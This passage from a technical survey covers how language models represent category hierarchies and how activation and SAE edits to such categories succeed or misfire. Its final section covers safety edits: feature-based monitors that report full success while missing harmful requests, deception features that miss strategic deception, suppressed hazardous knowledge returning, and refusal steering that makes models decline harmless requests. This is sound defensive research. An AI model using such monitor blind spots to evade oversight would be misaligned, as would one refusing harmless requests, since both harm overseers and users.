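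These results assume that exact category vectors exist and that the chosen inner product makes concepts perpendicular whenever one can change without the other. Whether a trained model comes close to meeting these assumptions has to be tested empirically.

### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B (an earlier model than the Gemma-2-2B used in the SAE experiments) on more than 900 WordNet categories. They treated the single tokens that WordNet places under a category as its members. They computed each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction along which the members have similar values. Simple averages gave more scattered results.

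For the first test, they computed each vector from 70% of a category's words and measured the other 30% along it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The held-out members were close to 1 and random words were close to 0. When they shuffled the embeddings among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0. So the vectors captured something that a category's words share, beyond the particular words used to compute them.

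The table shows how adding a contrast between two parent categories would change the log-odds in Gemma 2B, given as the mean and standard deviation over pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast within a category | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
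| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

On average, the edits changed their targets strongly and the contrasts within categories very little. But the theory requires the odds between every pair of words to stay the same, and the odds for individual pairs changed. For a mammal–reptile pair one standard deviation from the mean, the odds would change by a factor of more than three. Park and colleagues computed the vectors in this test from all the words, including those they tested, so the results may be better than they would be on new words.

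The third test measured the cosine similarity between each parent vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy in both models and for verbs in Gemma 2B. It was not close to zero in Gemma without whitening.

### Would random categories look the same?

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the results on perpendicular vectors and polytopes trivial. They found the same geometry in five made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, and again when they replaced Gemma's embeddings with random, untrained ones.

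Whitening is central to their argument. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and then any nested categories would pass the test. Take an invented category with the members "fork", "cloud" and "seven", and a subcategory containing only "fork". If f, c and s are perpendicular unit vectors for the three words, averaging the members gives

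parent = (f + c + s)/3

child = f

parent · (child − parent) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The result depends only on one list containing the other. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens but only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so the same argument holds approximately.

Simplices arise just as easily by chance. Four random points in a high-dimensional space almost never lie in one plane, so they form a tetrahedron, a simplex with four vertices, whatever they represent.

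Golechha and colleagues also objected that the vectors for joy and sadness, which are opposites, looked perpendicular instead of pointing in opposite directions. Park replied that their plot had not used a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he found a cosine similarity of 0.22 between the two emotions. The theory does not require opposites to have opposite vectors. Joy and sadness are both emotions, so they should share the vector for emotion and be somewhat similar.

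The final version of the paper by Park and colleagues adds three controls, which differ in how well they answer the objection. One replaces each parent with a random category. The cosine then moves far from zero, which they take as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain the result. But unrelated categories would produce this change because they are nearly perpendicular. If vectors z and r are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity between r and z − r is −0.71, because subtracting r makes the difference point partly away from r. The control shows that a child shares something with its real parent, as it would with the invented "fork" category.

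Another control shuffles the embeddings among the words but keeps the lists nested. The cosine stays near zero, as Golechha and colleagues would expect. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nested lists are enough to produce this result.

In the most informative control, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so a child's sample was no longer fully contained in its parent's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled embeddings but stayed near zero with the real ones. Unrelated words should produce a fall of this size. If the word vectors are perpendicular and each category vector is a simple average, the expected cosine is about −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. The cosine stays near zero for real categories because their words have something in common, whichever ones the sample includes.

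The objection therefore rules out the simplices as evidence of a hierarchy, and it shows that a cosine near zero is not sufficient evidence of one. It does not explain why the vectors can be used to identify held-out category members, or why the vectors for mammal and bird are similar in the real embeddings but nearly perpendicular in the shuffled ones. Gemma's output embeddings reflect WordNet's categories, but the perpendicular arrangement depends heavily on whitening and on how researchers compute the vectors.

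### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

If the geometry is real, it might still have a simple origin. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace it to how often words appear near each other. For words i and j, they use the measure

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they occurred independently. The measure is zero at chance level and positive for words that attract each other.

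In English Wikipedia, the average value falls roughly exponentially as the distance between two words in WordNet grows. Nava and Wyart therefore replace the actual values with a function of distance alone:

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

They apply this to word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The axes of these vectors come from the eigenvectors of the matrix M, which are the patterns of values over words that M rescales without otherwise changing. Words spread out more along axes with larger rescaling factors, or eigenvalues.

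Their example is a tree of seven words. "Organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", "plant" has the children "flower" and "tree", and "animal" has the children "bird" and "fish". Consider the pattern with +1 for "bird", −1 for "fish" and 0 for everything else. Multiplying it by M gives each word the value

f(distance to bird) − f(distance to fish)

Every word other than "bird" and "fish" is equally far from both, so its value is zero. "Bird" gets f(0) − f(2), and "fish" gets the negative of that. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue f(0) − f(2), or about 1.80. The pattern that separates "flower" from "tree" is an eigenvector for the same reason.

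A similar pattern separates the plant side from the animal side, with "organism" at zero because it is equally far from both. With only the words "plant" and "animal", the eigenvalue would again be f(0) − f(2). Including their children increases it, since "flower" is closer to "plant" and "tree" than to any word on the animal side. The broad split therefore has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones. The four largest eigenvalues under the fitted function are as follows.

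| Eigenvalue | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | Nothing, since all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | Plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
| 1.80 | Bird from fish |
| 1.80 | Flower from tree |

The other three range from 1.73 to 1.06 and involve differences between levels of the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits run from coarse to fine in any regular tree of this kind, as long as co-occurrence is positive and decreases with distance. Real WordNet trees are irregular, so they fit the theory only approximately.

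To test the prediction more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from a vocabulary of 11,735, using up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. They measured how much the leading axes of the real vectors overlapped with the predicted axes. In both word2vec and the output embeddings of Gemma 2B, the overlap was much higher than for shuffled words. They report similar conclusions for Gemma without whitening, so the objection of Golechha and colleagues applies less to this result.

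Vectors built from the fitted function alone also nearly passed the test by Park and colleagues, with each parent vector nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors. A model could therefore acquire this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Co-occurrence is enough to explain the pattern, but it has not yet been shown to cause it in Gemma, because the theory covers word2vec rather than language model training and the tests leave out ambiguous words.

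Because the bird–fish and flower–tree patterns have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. An editor who looks for category directions without labels, using a method such as principal component analysis, may therefore get a single direction that separates both birds from fish and flowers from trees, although the two distinctions are unrelated.

### Parents and children in the middle layers

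Editors usually work in the middle layers, and many of the things they want to edit have names longer than one token. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied both middle layers and multi-token names in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. Their data cover locations, research topics, people, organizations and organisms, with chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They tested two Llama and two Qwen3 models, and kept only the relations that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice test.

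For each domain and each level, they approximated the model's own computation from child to parent by a linear map:

parent ≈ W × child + b

They estimated W from eight examples by averaging how the parent's activation responds to small changes in the child's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the child's activation came from layer 12 and the parent's from layer 21. They then inverted W to turn each parent into a direction in the space of the children's activations. For Japan, this gives a vector for "part of Japan" that should resemble the activations for Osaka and Tokyo.

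Sakata and colleagues used these vectors to measure accuracy and causality. Accuracy is how often a child's activation has its largest inner product with the vector for the correct parent. Causality is how often an edit changes the model's answer as intended. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they subtracted the vector for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. The edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France. They trained the maps on some branches and tested them on others. For example, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested on Asia and Africa.

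The table compares two of the models on relations that all four had answered correctly.

| Domain | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Causality, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Qwen3 14B | Causality, Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| People | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

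A linear method can read much of the hierarchy from both models, but the edits succeeded less often. The gap is largest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the vectors identified the parent 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Sakata and colleagues suggest that this model may not linearly encode the information that determines its answer. Prompt format also affected the success rate, which rose from 67% to 82% for people in Llama 3.2 3B when a plain sentence ending in "is a" replaced the multiple-choice format.

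The maps produced better directions than two simpler methods. For the category "people" in Llama 3.1 8B, edits with the maps succeeded 65% of the time on the model's full test set, compared with 32% for directions from a linear classifier and 10% for averages of the children's activations. Sadeghi and Becker, by contrast, found that differences between averages steered truthfulness well. The studies used different categories and measures of success, so neither method is clearly better for a new category. Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and other settings that gave their maps the best scores, which may have favoured the maps in the comparison.

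### Separate subspaces for separate domains

The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to about 150–250 dimensions, in models with 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. The dimensions used differ between domains. When they trained a map on one domain and tested it on another in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. An editor who finds a direction that seems to express "belongs to" among locations can't expect it to control the same relation among animals.

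The domains nevertheless had a similar internal arrangement. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for parents clustered first by branch, such as Africa and Asia, and often separated by level within a branch. Sakata and colleagues compared the shapes of these sets of vectors with a method that ignores their position and orientation. The average distance between two domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain and sets of nouns from ordinary text. Because the method ignores orientation, similar shapes do not show that the domains share a direction an editor could use.

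Individual errors show that the categories at different levels are not always consistent. For Leping, a city in China, the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong country, India, but the right region, Eastern Asia, which does not include India. They placed the New York Times Company among consumer goods companies instead of media companies, but still among companies. They placed the dolphin in Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but then gave fish instead of mammals as the broader category.

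Since the test included only relations that the model had answered correctly, the dolphin error probably comes from the linear map rather than from false information in the model. Texts often mention dolphins together with fish, which could also contribute, but Sakata and colleagues did not test this. An editor who used the "fish" vector to change what a model writes about fish might also change what it writes about dolphins.

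### What carries over to an edit

The results on perpendicular categories and coarse-to-fine splits mainly describe output embeddings. No layers follow an edit at that point, so one inner product gives the exact change in the log-odds. After an edit in a middle layer, the remaining layers process the altered activation, and the effect can depend on the text.

Park and colleagues note that their whitening works only for the final layer and that the geometry of the internal layers is an open question. An editor who compares SAE directions in a middle layer is using ordinary coordinates, and even Gemma's output embeddings lacked the perpendicular pattern in those coordinates. Peng and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions, but they studied embedding models, so their result doesn't settle the question. For now, the editor has to measure the effect on each child, because adding a parent's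 direction in a middle layer may well change the balance among its children.

Both studies of output embeddings also need a list of single tokens for each category, which is easy to make for animals but not for deception or sycophancy.

Sakata and colleagues came closer to real edits by changing activations inside the model and observing its answers. They got Llama 3.1 8B to treat Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but failed to get it to treat LeBron James as a tennis player instead of a basketball player. Their measure compares only the old parent category with the new one, so it can't show whether the model still treated Hank Aaron as an athlete after the edit.

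## Choosing the level at which to edit

A vector for "baseball player" may also contain "athlete" and "person". If an editor changes Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, whether the model still represents him as an athlete depends on how much of the old vector the editor removes.

### A worked example

Suppose a model uses two dimensions for animals, with these category vectors:

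animal = (1, 0)

bird = (1, 1)

fish = (1, −1)

The first number is the part that every animal shares, and the second is the part specific to the child, which separates birds from fish. The table shows how five edits change three activations.

| Edit | Bird (1, 1) becomes | Fish (1, −1) becomes | Unspecified animal (1, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the bird vector | (0, 0) | (0, −2) | (0, −1) |
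| Erase the component along bird | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Erase the component along bird − animal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Add fish − bird | (1, −1) | (1, −3) | (1, −2) |
| Erase the component along animal | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) |

The first two edits remove both "animal" and "bird" from a bird activation. Erasing the bird direction also changes the activation for an unspecified animal into half of a fish activation, which an editor would probably not expect.

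Adding fish − bird, which is (0, −2), turns a bird into a fish and leaves the first number at 1. Sakata and colleagues made this kind of edit by subtracting the vector for France and adding the one for Germany. The bird-to-fish edit overshoots on anything that was not a bird, so the editor should apply it only where the model represents a bird.

Erasing the direction bird − animal turns a bird into an unspecified animal. If bird and fish are the only children of animal, it does the same to a fish, because bird − animal and fish − animal lie on one line. This side effect shrinks as the number of children grows. If b children are spaced evenly around their parent, their differences from the parent add up to zero, and any two of these differences have a cosine similarity of −1/(b − 1), which is −1 for two children, −0.5 for three and about −0.04 for 25.

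### The general rule and its conditions

With more than two levels, a category vector is a sum of steps down the tree. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, use such sums to identify what an image shows:

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

To edit at a given level, an editor keeps the steps above it and changes the step at that level and all those below. Removing only the last step turns a cat into an unspecified mammal. Turning the cat into a bird requires replacing both lower steps. Adding only bird − mammal to the cat gives bird + (cat − mammal), a bird that keeps whatever distinguishes cats from other mammals.

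*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes the same choice using two representations of a category. It gives "dog" one feature for whether something is a dog and a small subspace in which each point is a breed. Editing the feature changes whether the model represents a dog, while editing within the subspace changes only the breed.

The rule leaves the parent unchanged only if each step is perpendicular to it. Suppose bird is (1.3, 1) and fish is (0.7, −1). Then fish − bird is (−0.6, −2), and the edit lowers "animal" from 1.3 to 0.7 while changing the kind. An editor can detect this by taking the inner product of the planned edit with the parent vector, and correct it by removing the edit's component along the parent.

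Embeddings probably have enough dimensions to represent a hierarchy with perpendicular steps. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a tree with L levels and b children per category needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. For WordNet's depth and largest number of children, that minimum is 38, and the CLIP embeddings they use have 768 dimensions. But the evidence for perpendicular steps in language models comes mainly from output embeddings, and Nava and Wyart argue that a hierarchy can appear in the geometry without exactly perpendicular directions.

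The strength of the activation matters too. If a model represents a bird only weakly, as (0.6, 0.6), adding (0, −2) gives (0.6, −1.4), which represents a fish much more strongly than the original represented a bird.

In an SAE, a child feature's decoder direction may well include the parent's direction. When Zhang and colleagues added parent and child directions to the activations in layer 6 of Pythia-160m, both raised the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount. This matches the worked example, where adding either (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises "animal" by 1. An editor who strengthens a bird feature should therefore expect to strengthen "animal" as well.

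An editor can isolate the child's own part by removing the component of its direction that lies along the parent's, rather than subtracting the parent's whole direction. Decoder directions usually have length 1, so if "animal" is (1, 0) and "bird" combines it equally with a bird-specific part, "bird" is about (0.71, 0.71). Subtracting "animal" from "bird" leaves (−0.29, 0.71), which would weaken "animal", whereas removing the component leaves (0, 0.71).

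The child's encoder vector is not a substitute for its decoder direction. According to a derivation in *Tree SAE* (2026), training makes the encoder vector nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction. In the worked example, the encoder vector would point along (0, 1), so an editor who mistook it for the full bird vector would leave out "animal".

### Whether properties follow the category

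An editor who reclassifies a bird as a fish would want the model to say that it has gills and no feathers. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) tested in *TAXI* whether a thing's properties change along with its category. They assigned animals, foods, vehicles and other everyday things to a new category of the same broad kind, for instance by making a Labrador a type of cow. Their dataset has 976 such edits and 9,168 multiple-choice questions about properties.

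Two of their scores, invariance and consistency, correspond to the two numbers in the worked example. Invariance is accuracy on properties that the old and new categories share, such as those of animals in general. Consistency is accuracy on properties that only the new category has.

They edited Llama-2 7B by fine-tuning and with ROME, a method that makes a small, targeted change to the weights. They also tested the unedited model with a prompt that began with an instruction to imagine that the new category was true. Nineteen people answered similar questions after the same instruction.

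| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the new category | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Shared properties (invariance) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| New properties (consistency) | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning made the model choose the new category almost every time, but its answers about new properties were no better than guessing (about 0.25). Asking the edited model what kind of thing a Labrador is would therefore be a poor test of the edit. The shared properties mostly survived, but ROME's score of 0.76 is unimpressive because a model with no edit scores 0.78.

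Edits worked slightly better on atypical members of a category, such as a Pekingese, than on typical ones, such as a Labrador. With ROME, consistency was 0.45 for atypical members and 0.40 for typical ones.

These results are mainly of historical interest, because Llama-2 7B dates from 2023. Even with the new category stated in the prompt, the model scored 0.47 where people scored 0.86, so part of the shortfall probably came from its weak reasoning rather than the editing methods. TAXI didn't test edits to features, but its two lists of questions can be used to check any edit that moves something between categories. Errors about shared properties suggest that the edit damaged the parent category, and errors about new properties suggest that it did not fully change the kind.

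### Three ways to edit a category

An editor who wants to weaken "bird" could change one general bird feature, change the features for every kind of bird, or compute a direction from labelled examples. Each method misses different cases and causes different damage.

| What the editor changes | Cases the edit can miss | What else it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| One parent feature | Birds on which the feature is silent or weak | Anything else that activates the feature |
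| All the child features | Kinds with no feature of their own, and mentions of birds in general | "Animal" and other parents that the child directions contain |
| A direction from examples | Kinds and contexts in which the model uses a different direction | Whatever else differed between the two sets of examples |

The first row assumes that the editor ablates or rescales the parent feature instead of subtracting its direction everywhere.

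When editors build a direction from examples, their choice of non-members determines the level of category it captures. If furniture has the vector (0, 0) alongside the ideal vectors used earlier, the average difference between birds and furniture is (1, 1), which includes "animal", while the difference between birds and fish is (0, 2), which leaves it out. So someone who wants to weaken "bird" and preserve "animal" should contrast birds with other animals, preferably many kinds, so that the direction doesn't simply point away from fish.

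### Do SAEs contain usable hierarchies?

Editing a parent feature or all of its children works only if the SAE has such features and they fire together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues tested this on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). They trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 features, on representations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and from Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images.

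They set seven requirements for a useful hierarchy. Each feature should correspond to a concept that people understand, children should be more specific than their parents, and siblings should resemble one another. The other four requirements concern activations, and each has its own score:

activation implication = P(parent active | child active)

refinement frequency = P(at least one child active | parent active)

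activation dominance = P(parent at least as strong as child | both active)

conditional correlation = rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on inputs with an active child

The first two scores measure how far an edit will reach. Activation implication is the share of a child's cases on which ablating the parent has any effect. Refinement frequency is the share of the parent's cases reached by an edit to all its children.

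Grandien and colleagues compared the specificity of features by measuring how similar the images that activate each feature are. This is a reasonable stand-in for human judgment. They tested it on ImageNet, an image collection whose categories people arranged in a hierarchy, and the child category scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs.

Most of the SAEs have no explicit hierarchy, so the researchers built one. They linked a parent to a child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's activations, weighted by strength. The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

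| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Parents | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | Sensible groups, but children seldom fire with their parents |
| EWG-SAE, with features in separate groups | 974 | 168 | No better than TopK |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | Better joint activation, but mostly abstract features |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 1,372 | Several levels, and children often fire with their parents |
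| H-SAE, with a built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | Consistent joint activation, but children with no clear meaning |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | No parent–child links |

The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity limits came closest to what an editor needs. It learns to rebuild each input several times, using a different number of active features each time. H-SAE guarantees that child features fire only with their parents, but the children were usually less coherent than the parents they were supposed to refine. The ranking was broadly similar for all three models, so Grandien and colleagues attributed most of the problems to how SAEs are trained.

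Even the best hierarchy contained groups that an editor would not want. Its "birds" feature also covered angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. A feature for "pool" had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with text, and the shared word apparently led it to group these images. An editor who wanted to remove swimming pools would do better to edit the swimming pool feature than its parent.

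In the same SAE, refinement frequency was lowest for the broadest features and increased at lower levels of the tree. Editing all of a feature's children is therefore least effective for the broadest categories, where an editor might most want a shortcut.

Under the 90% rule, a child feature gets no link to its parent if it often keeps the parent from activating, as in the hard absorption described earlier. An edit to the parent and all its linked children would therefore miss that child.

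### Soft absorption

A parent feature can stay active and still be unreliable. Grandien and colleagues found that in every type of SAE with a hierarchy, including both Matryoshka designs, a substantial number of parents became weaker as their strongest child became stronger. They call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption described earlier in toy SAEs. It did not affect every group, since the average correlation between parent and strongest child was positive.

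Suppose a "bird" feature has a value of 1 on a vague mention of a bird but only 0.2 on an unmistakable owl, where the "owl" feature is very strong. Ablating "bird" removes five times as much of its direction from the vague mention as from the owl, so the edit is weakest on some of the clearest members of the category. Low activation dominance or conditional correlation can be a sign of this problem.

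A strong child with a weaker parent isn't always an error. Grandien and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which a model can identify an egg with high confidence, but not that it came from a chicken. They therefore judge these scores over a whole dataset rather than image by image.

If the parent and child features clearly mean what they should, the activation scores matter most for steering. Otherwise, the editor should first check what the features mean, since a parent that covers angels can have excellent activation scores. Grandien and colleagues did not steer any models, so how well these scores predict an edit's success is still unknown.

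### Erasing many children from an image model

Erasing many specific concepts from an image generator can damage its ability to draw the general category they belong to. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used existing methods to erase celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model. As they erased more celebrities, the model became worse at drawing "a person". When they erased 30 people or birds, several methods left the model unable to produce coherent images of the general category.

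Their remedy is to group the targets under parents, such as "bird" for macaws, jays and bald eagles, and to erase each group with one shared add-on to the weights. For an input h, a layer with weights W then computes

output = Wh + ABh

Tu and colleagues train only A. They fix B in advance so that it filters out the directions used by descriptions of the parent. For the prompt "bird", Bh is therefore close to zero and the edit does almost nothing. For "macaw", the edit can act only on what distinguishes a macaw from birds in general. This applies the rule from the worked example to weights instead of activations.

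Researchers erased 30 objects, 30 celebrities and four terms for sexual content at once, and compared their method with MACE, an earlier method that trains a separate add-on for each target. They then used classifiers to identify the subjects of the generated images, and the CLIP score to measure how well each image fit its prompt.

| | MACE | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Erased objects still recognised | 9.2% | 4.2% |
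| Erased celebrities still recognised | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Other objects recognised | 50.6% | 65.0% |
| Other celebrities recognised | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| CLIP score for parent categories | 25.51 | 26.09 |

The new method preserved more, but even it badly damaged objects it was not meant to remove, compared with the baseline before any erasure, when the classifier recognised about 97% of the objects. Protecting the parent category evidently does not protect all of its other children or unrelated categories.

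The choice of B also explains less of the improvement than the theory suggests. In a separate comparison, an ordinary add-on in which training changed both A and B scored 25.19 on parent categories. Fixing B at random values raised the score to 26.08, and choosing B to avoid the parent raised it only to 26.21, so most of the gain came simply from fixing B. Avoiding the parent helped other celebrities more, raising the share that the classifier recognised from 81.1% to 83.4%.

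Grouping the targets mainly saved storage. Without it, the add-ons took up four times as much space and the score for parents fell slightly, to 25.98. Tu and colleagues expect their method to work less well on targets that have little in common, and some of their groups had only one member. The "dog" group, for example, contained only "dalmatian".

### When to split a category first

A direction computed from examples has a different weakness, since the model may represent the same category differently from one context to the next. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure this with a quantity they call concept granularity. They wrote definitions of 20 concepts, such as "humorous", "evil" and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, they used five pairs of prompts, one asking the model to show the concept and the other asking it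 not to, and applied every pair to 100 questions. This gave 500 difference vectors per layer. Granularity is

G = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine similarity between vectors for the same question, and A is the average over all pairs of vectors. The researchers average G over the model's layers.

Suppose half the questions are about songbirds and half about penguins, and the model uses perpendicular directions for the two. Vectors for the same question agree perfectly, so γ is 1. About half of all pairs mix the two kinds of bird, so A is about 0.5 and G is about 2. The average direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of the two directions. If the editor splits the category, G falls to 1 in each half.

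Real concepts in Gemma 3 27B gave less extreme values of G, from 0.73 for "hallucinating" to 1.18 for a habit of citing books and news media. G can fall below 1 because vectors for different questions can come from the same pair of prompts, while vectors for the same question never do. A low value can therefore mean that the wording of the prompts matters a lot, so editors should also look at γ and A separately.

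Robertson and colleagues then searched for the best layer and steering strength for each concept in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for expressing the concept and for coherence, and the steering result was the average of the two scores. Granularity correlated at 0.44 with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best result, and at −0.46 with the best result. The main text gives a rank correlation of 0.37 for the number of trials. High granularity is thus a warning sign, but it leaves about four-fifths of the variation in the best result unexplained.

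Specific concepts tended to have higher granularity than abstract ones, which may surprise an editor who expects narrow concepts to be easier to edit. One exception was "evil", a broad concept that had high granularity in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B and the worst steering result in both.

Selecting or weighting prompts differently did little to improve steering. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, compared with 16% for the choice of prompts, and the combination of the two accounted for the rest. In tests on eight concepts in Gemma 3 27B, giving more weight to the consistent prompts improved the steering result by 0.1 points, and dropping the least consistent one lowered it by 0.7. Keeping only prompts that agreed with one another helped in a few cases, by at most 3.2 points.

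A high value of G therefore suggests splitting the category by context before collecting more prompts. It doesn't show where to split, because the directions may vary with the topic or type of request rather than with subcategories a person would name. An editor can try a grouping, such as songbirds and penguins, and recalculate A within each group. If A rises towards γ, separate directions for the groups are worth testing. If A barely changes, either the grouping is wrong or the direction varies too much from question to question for any small set of groups to work. Robertson and colleagues suggest choosing a direction for each context as the model runs, but they have not tested this.

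## What mismatches mean for safety edits

An editor who wants a model to write less about birds can accept an edit that misses penguins. With a safety edit, the missed cases may be the dangerous ones, and some users will look for them.

### Three ways a safety edit can go wrong

An edit to a feature can miss members of the category that don't activate it. It can also damage harmless behaviour that activates the same feature. A check that relies on that feature can pass even when the edit has failed, because it misses the same cases.

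Suppose a model answers 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful. An editor finds a feature that fires on 800 of the harmful requests and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones, and makes the model decline whenever the feature fires. The edited model still answers 200 harmful requests, and it declines more harmless requests than harmful ones. A test that used only harmful requests would show the model declining 80% of them, but would miss the harmless requests it also declines.

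| Check | Failures found | Success reported |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor counts answered requests on which the feature fires | 0 | 100% |
| People read the replies to 100 harmful requests on which the feature fires | 0 | 100% |
| People read the replies to 100 harmful requests drawn from all 1,000 | About 20 | About 80% |

Human readers don't help in the second check, because the editor used the feature to choose what they read. A larger sample chosen the same way would also show no failures.

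*The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features labelled as deception or lying in the Gemma Scope SAEs did not activate on obvious examples of strategic deception. A monitor built on those features would have missed these examples. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behaviour suppressed by an SAE edit, including correct answers about hazardous biology, could return while the edited features still appeared suppressed.

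### Harmfulness and refusal

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, so refusing a request is different from judging it harmful. Refusal is a tempting target for safety edits because it is easy to observe. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for both refusal and the judgement of harmfulness inside chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

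They compared activations at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole input, which comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then scored other instructions by

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

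where a positive score means that activation h is closer to the refused harmful group. The informative cases are those in which harmfulness and refusal come apart. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a harmless question about finance.

| Instruction | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
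| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, and those at the end of the input grouped mainly by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But steering along either one could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. An editor who only counted refusals could easily mistake one direction for the other.

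To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answer from "No" towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to make the model use the language of refusal without making it treat the request as harmful.

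The harmfulness directions varied more between types of risk than the refusal directions did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other risks, compared with 0.89 for refusal. An edit to refusal is therefore likely to affect many kinds of risk at once.

### Editing refusal instead of judgement

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a refusal direction built from SAE features in Gemma and Llama models raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. An editor who treats "refuses" as "judges harmful" may wrongly conclude that such an edit has made the model better at recognising harm.

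A model that answers a harmful request may fail to represent the harm, or it may represent the harm without refusing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these problems need different remedies but can't be told apart by refusal rates. The first calls for more or better safety data, and the second for repairing the link between the representation and the refusal. An editor who relies on refusal rates alone may therefore choose the wrong repair.

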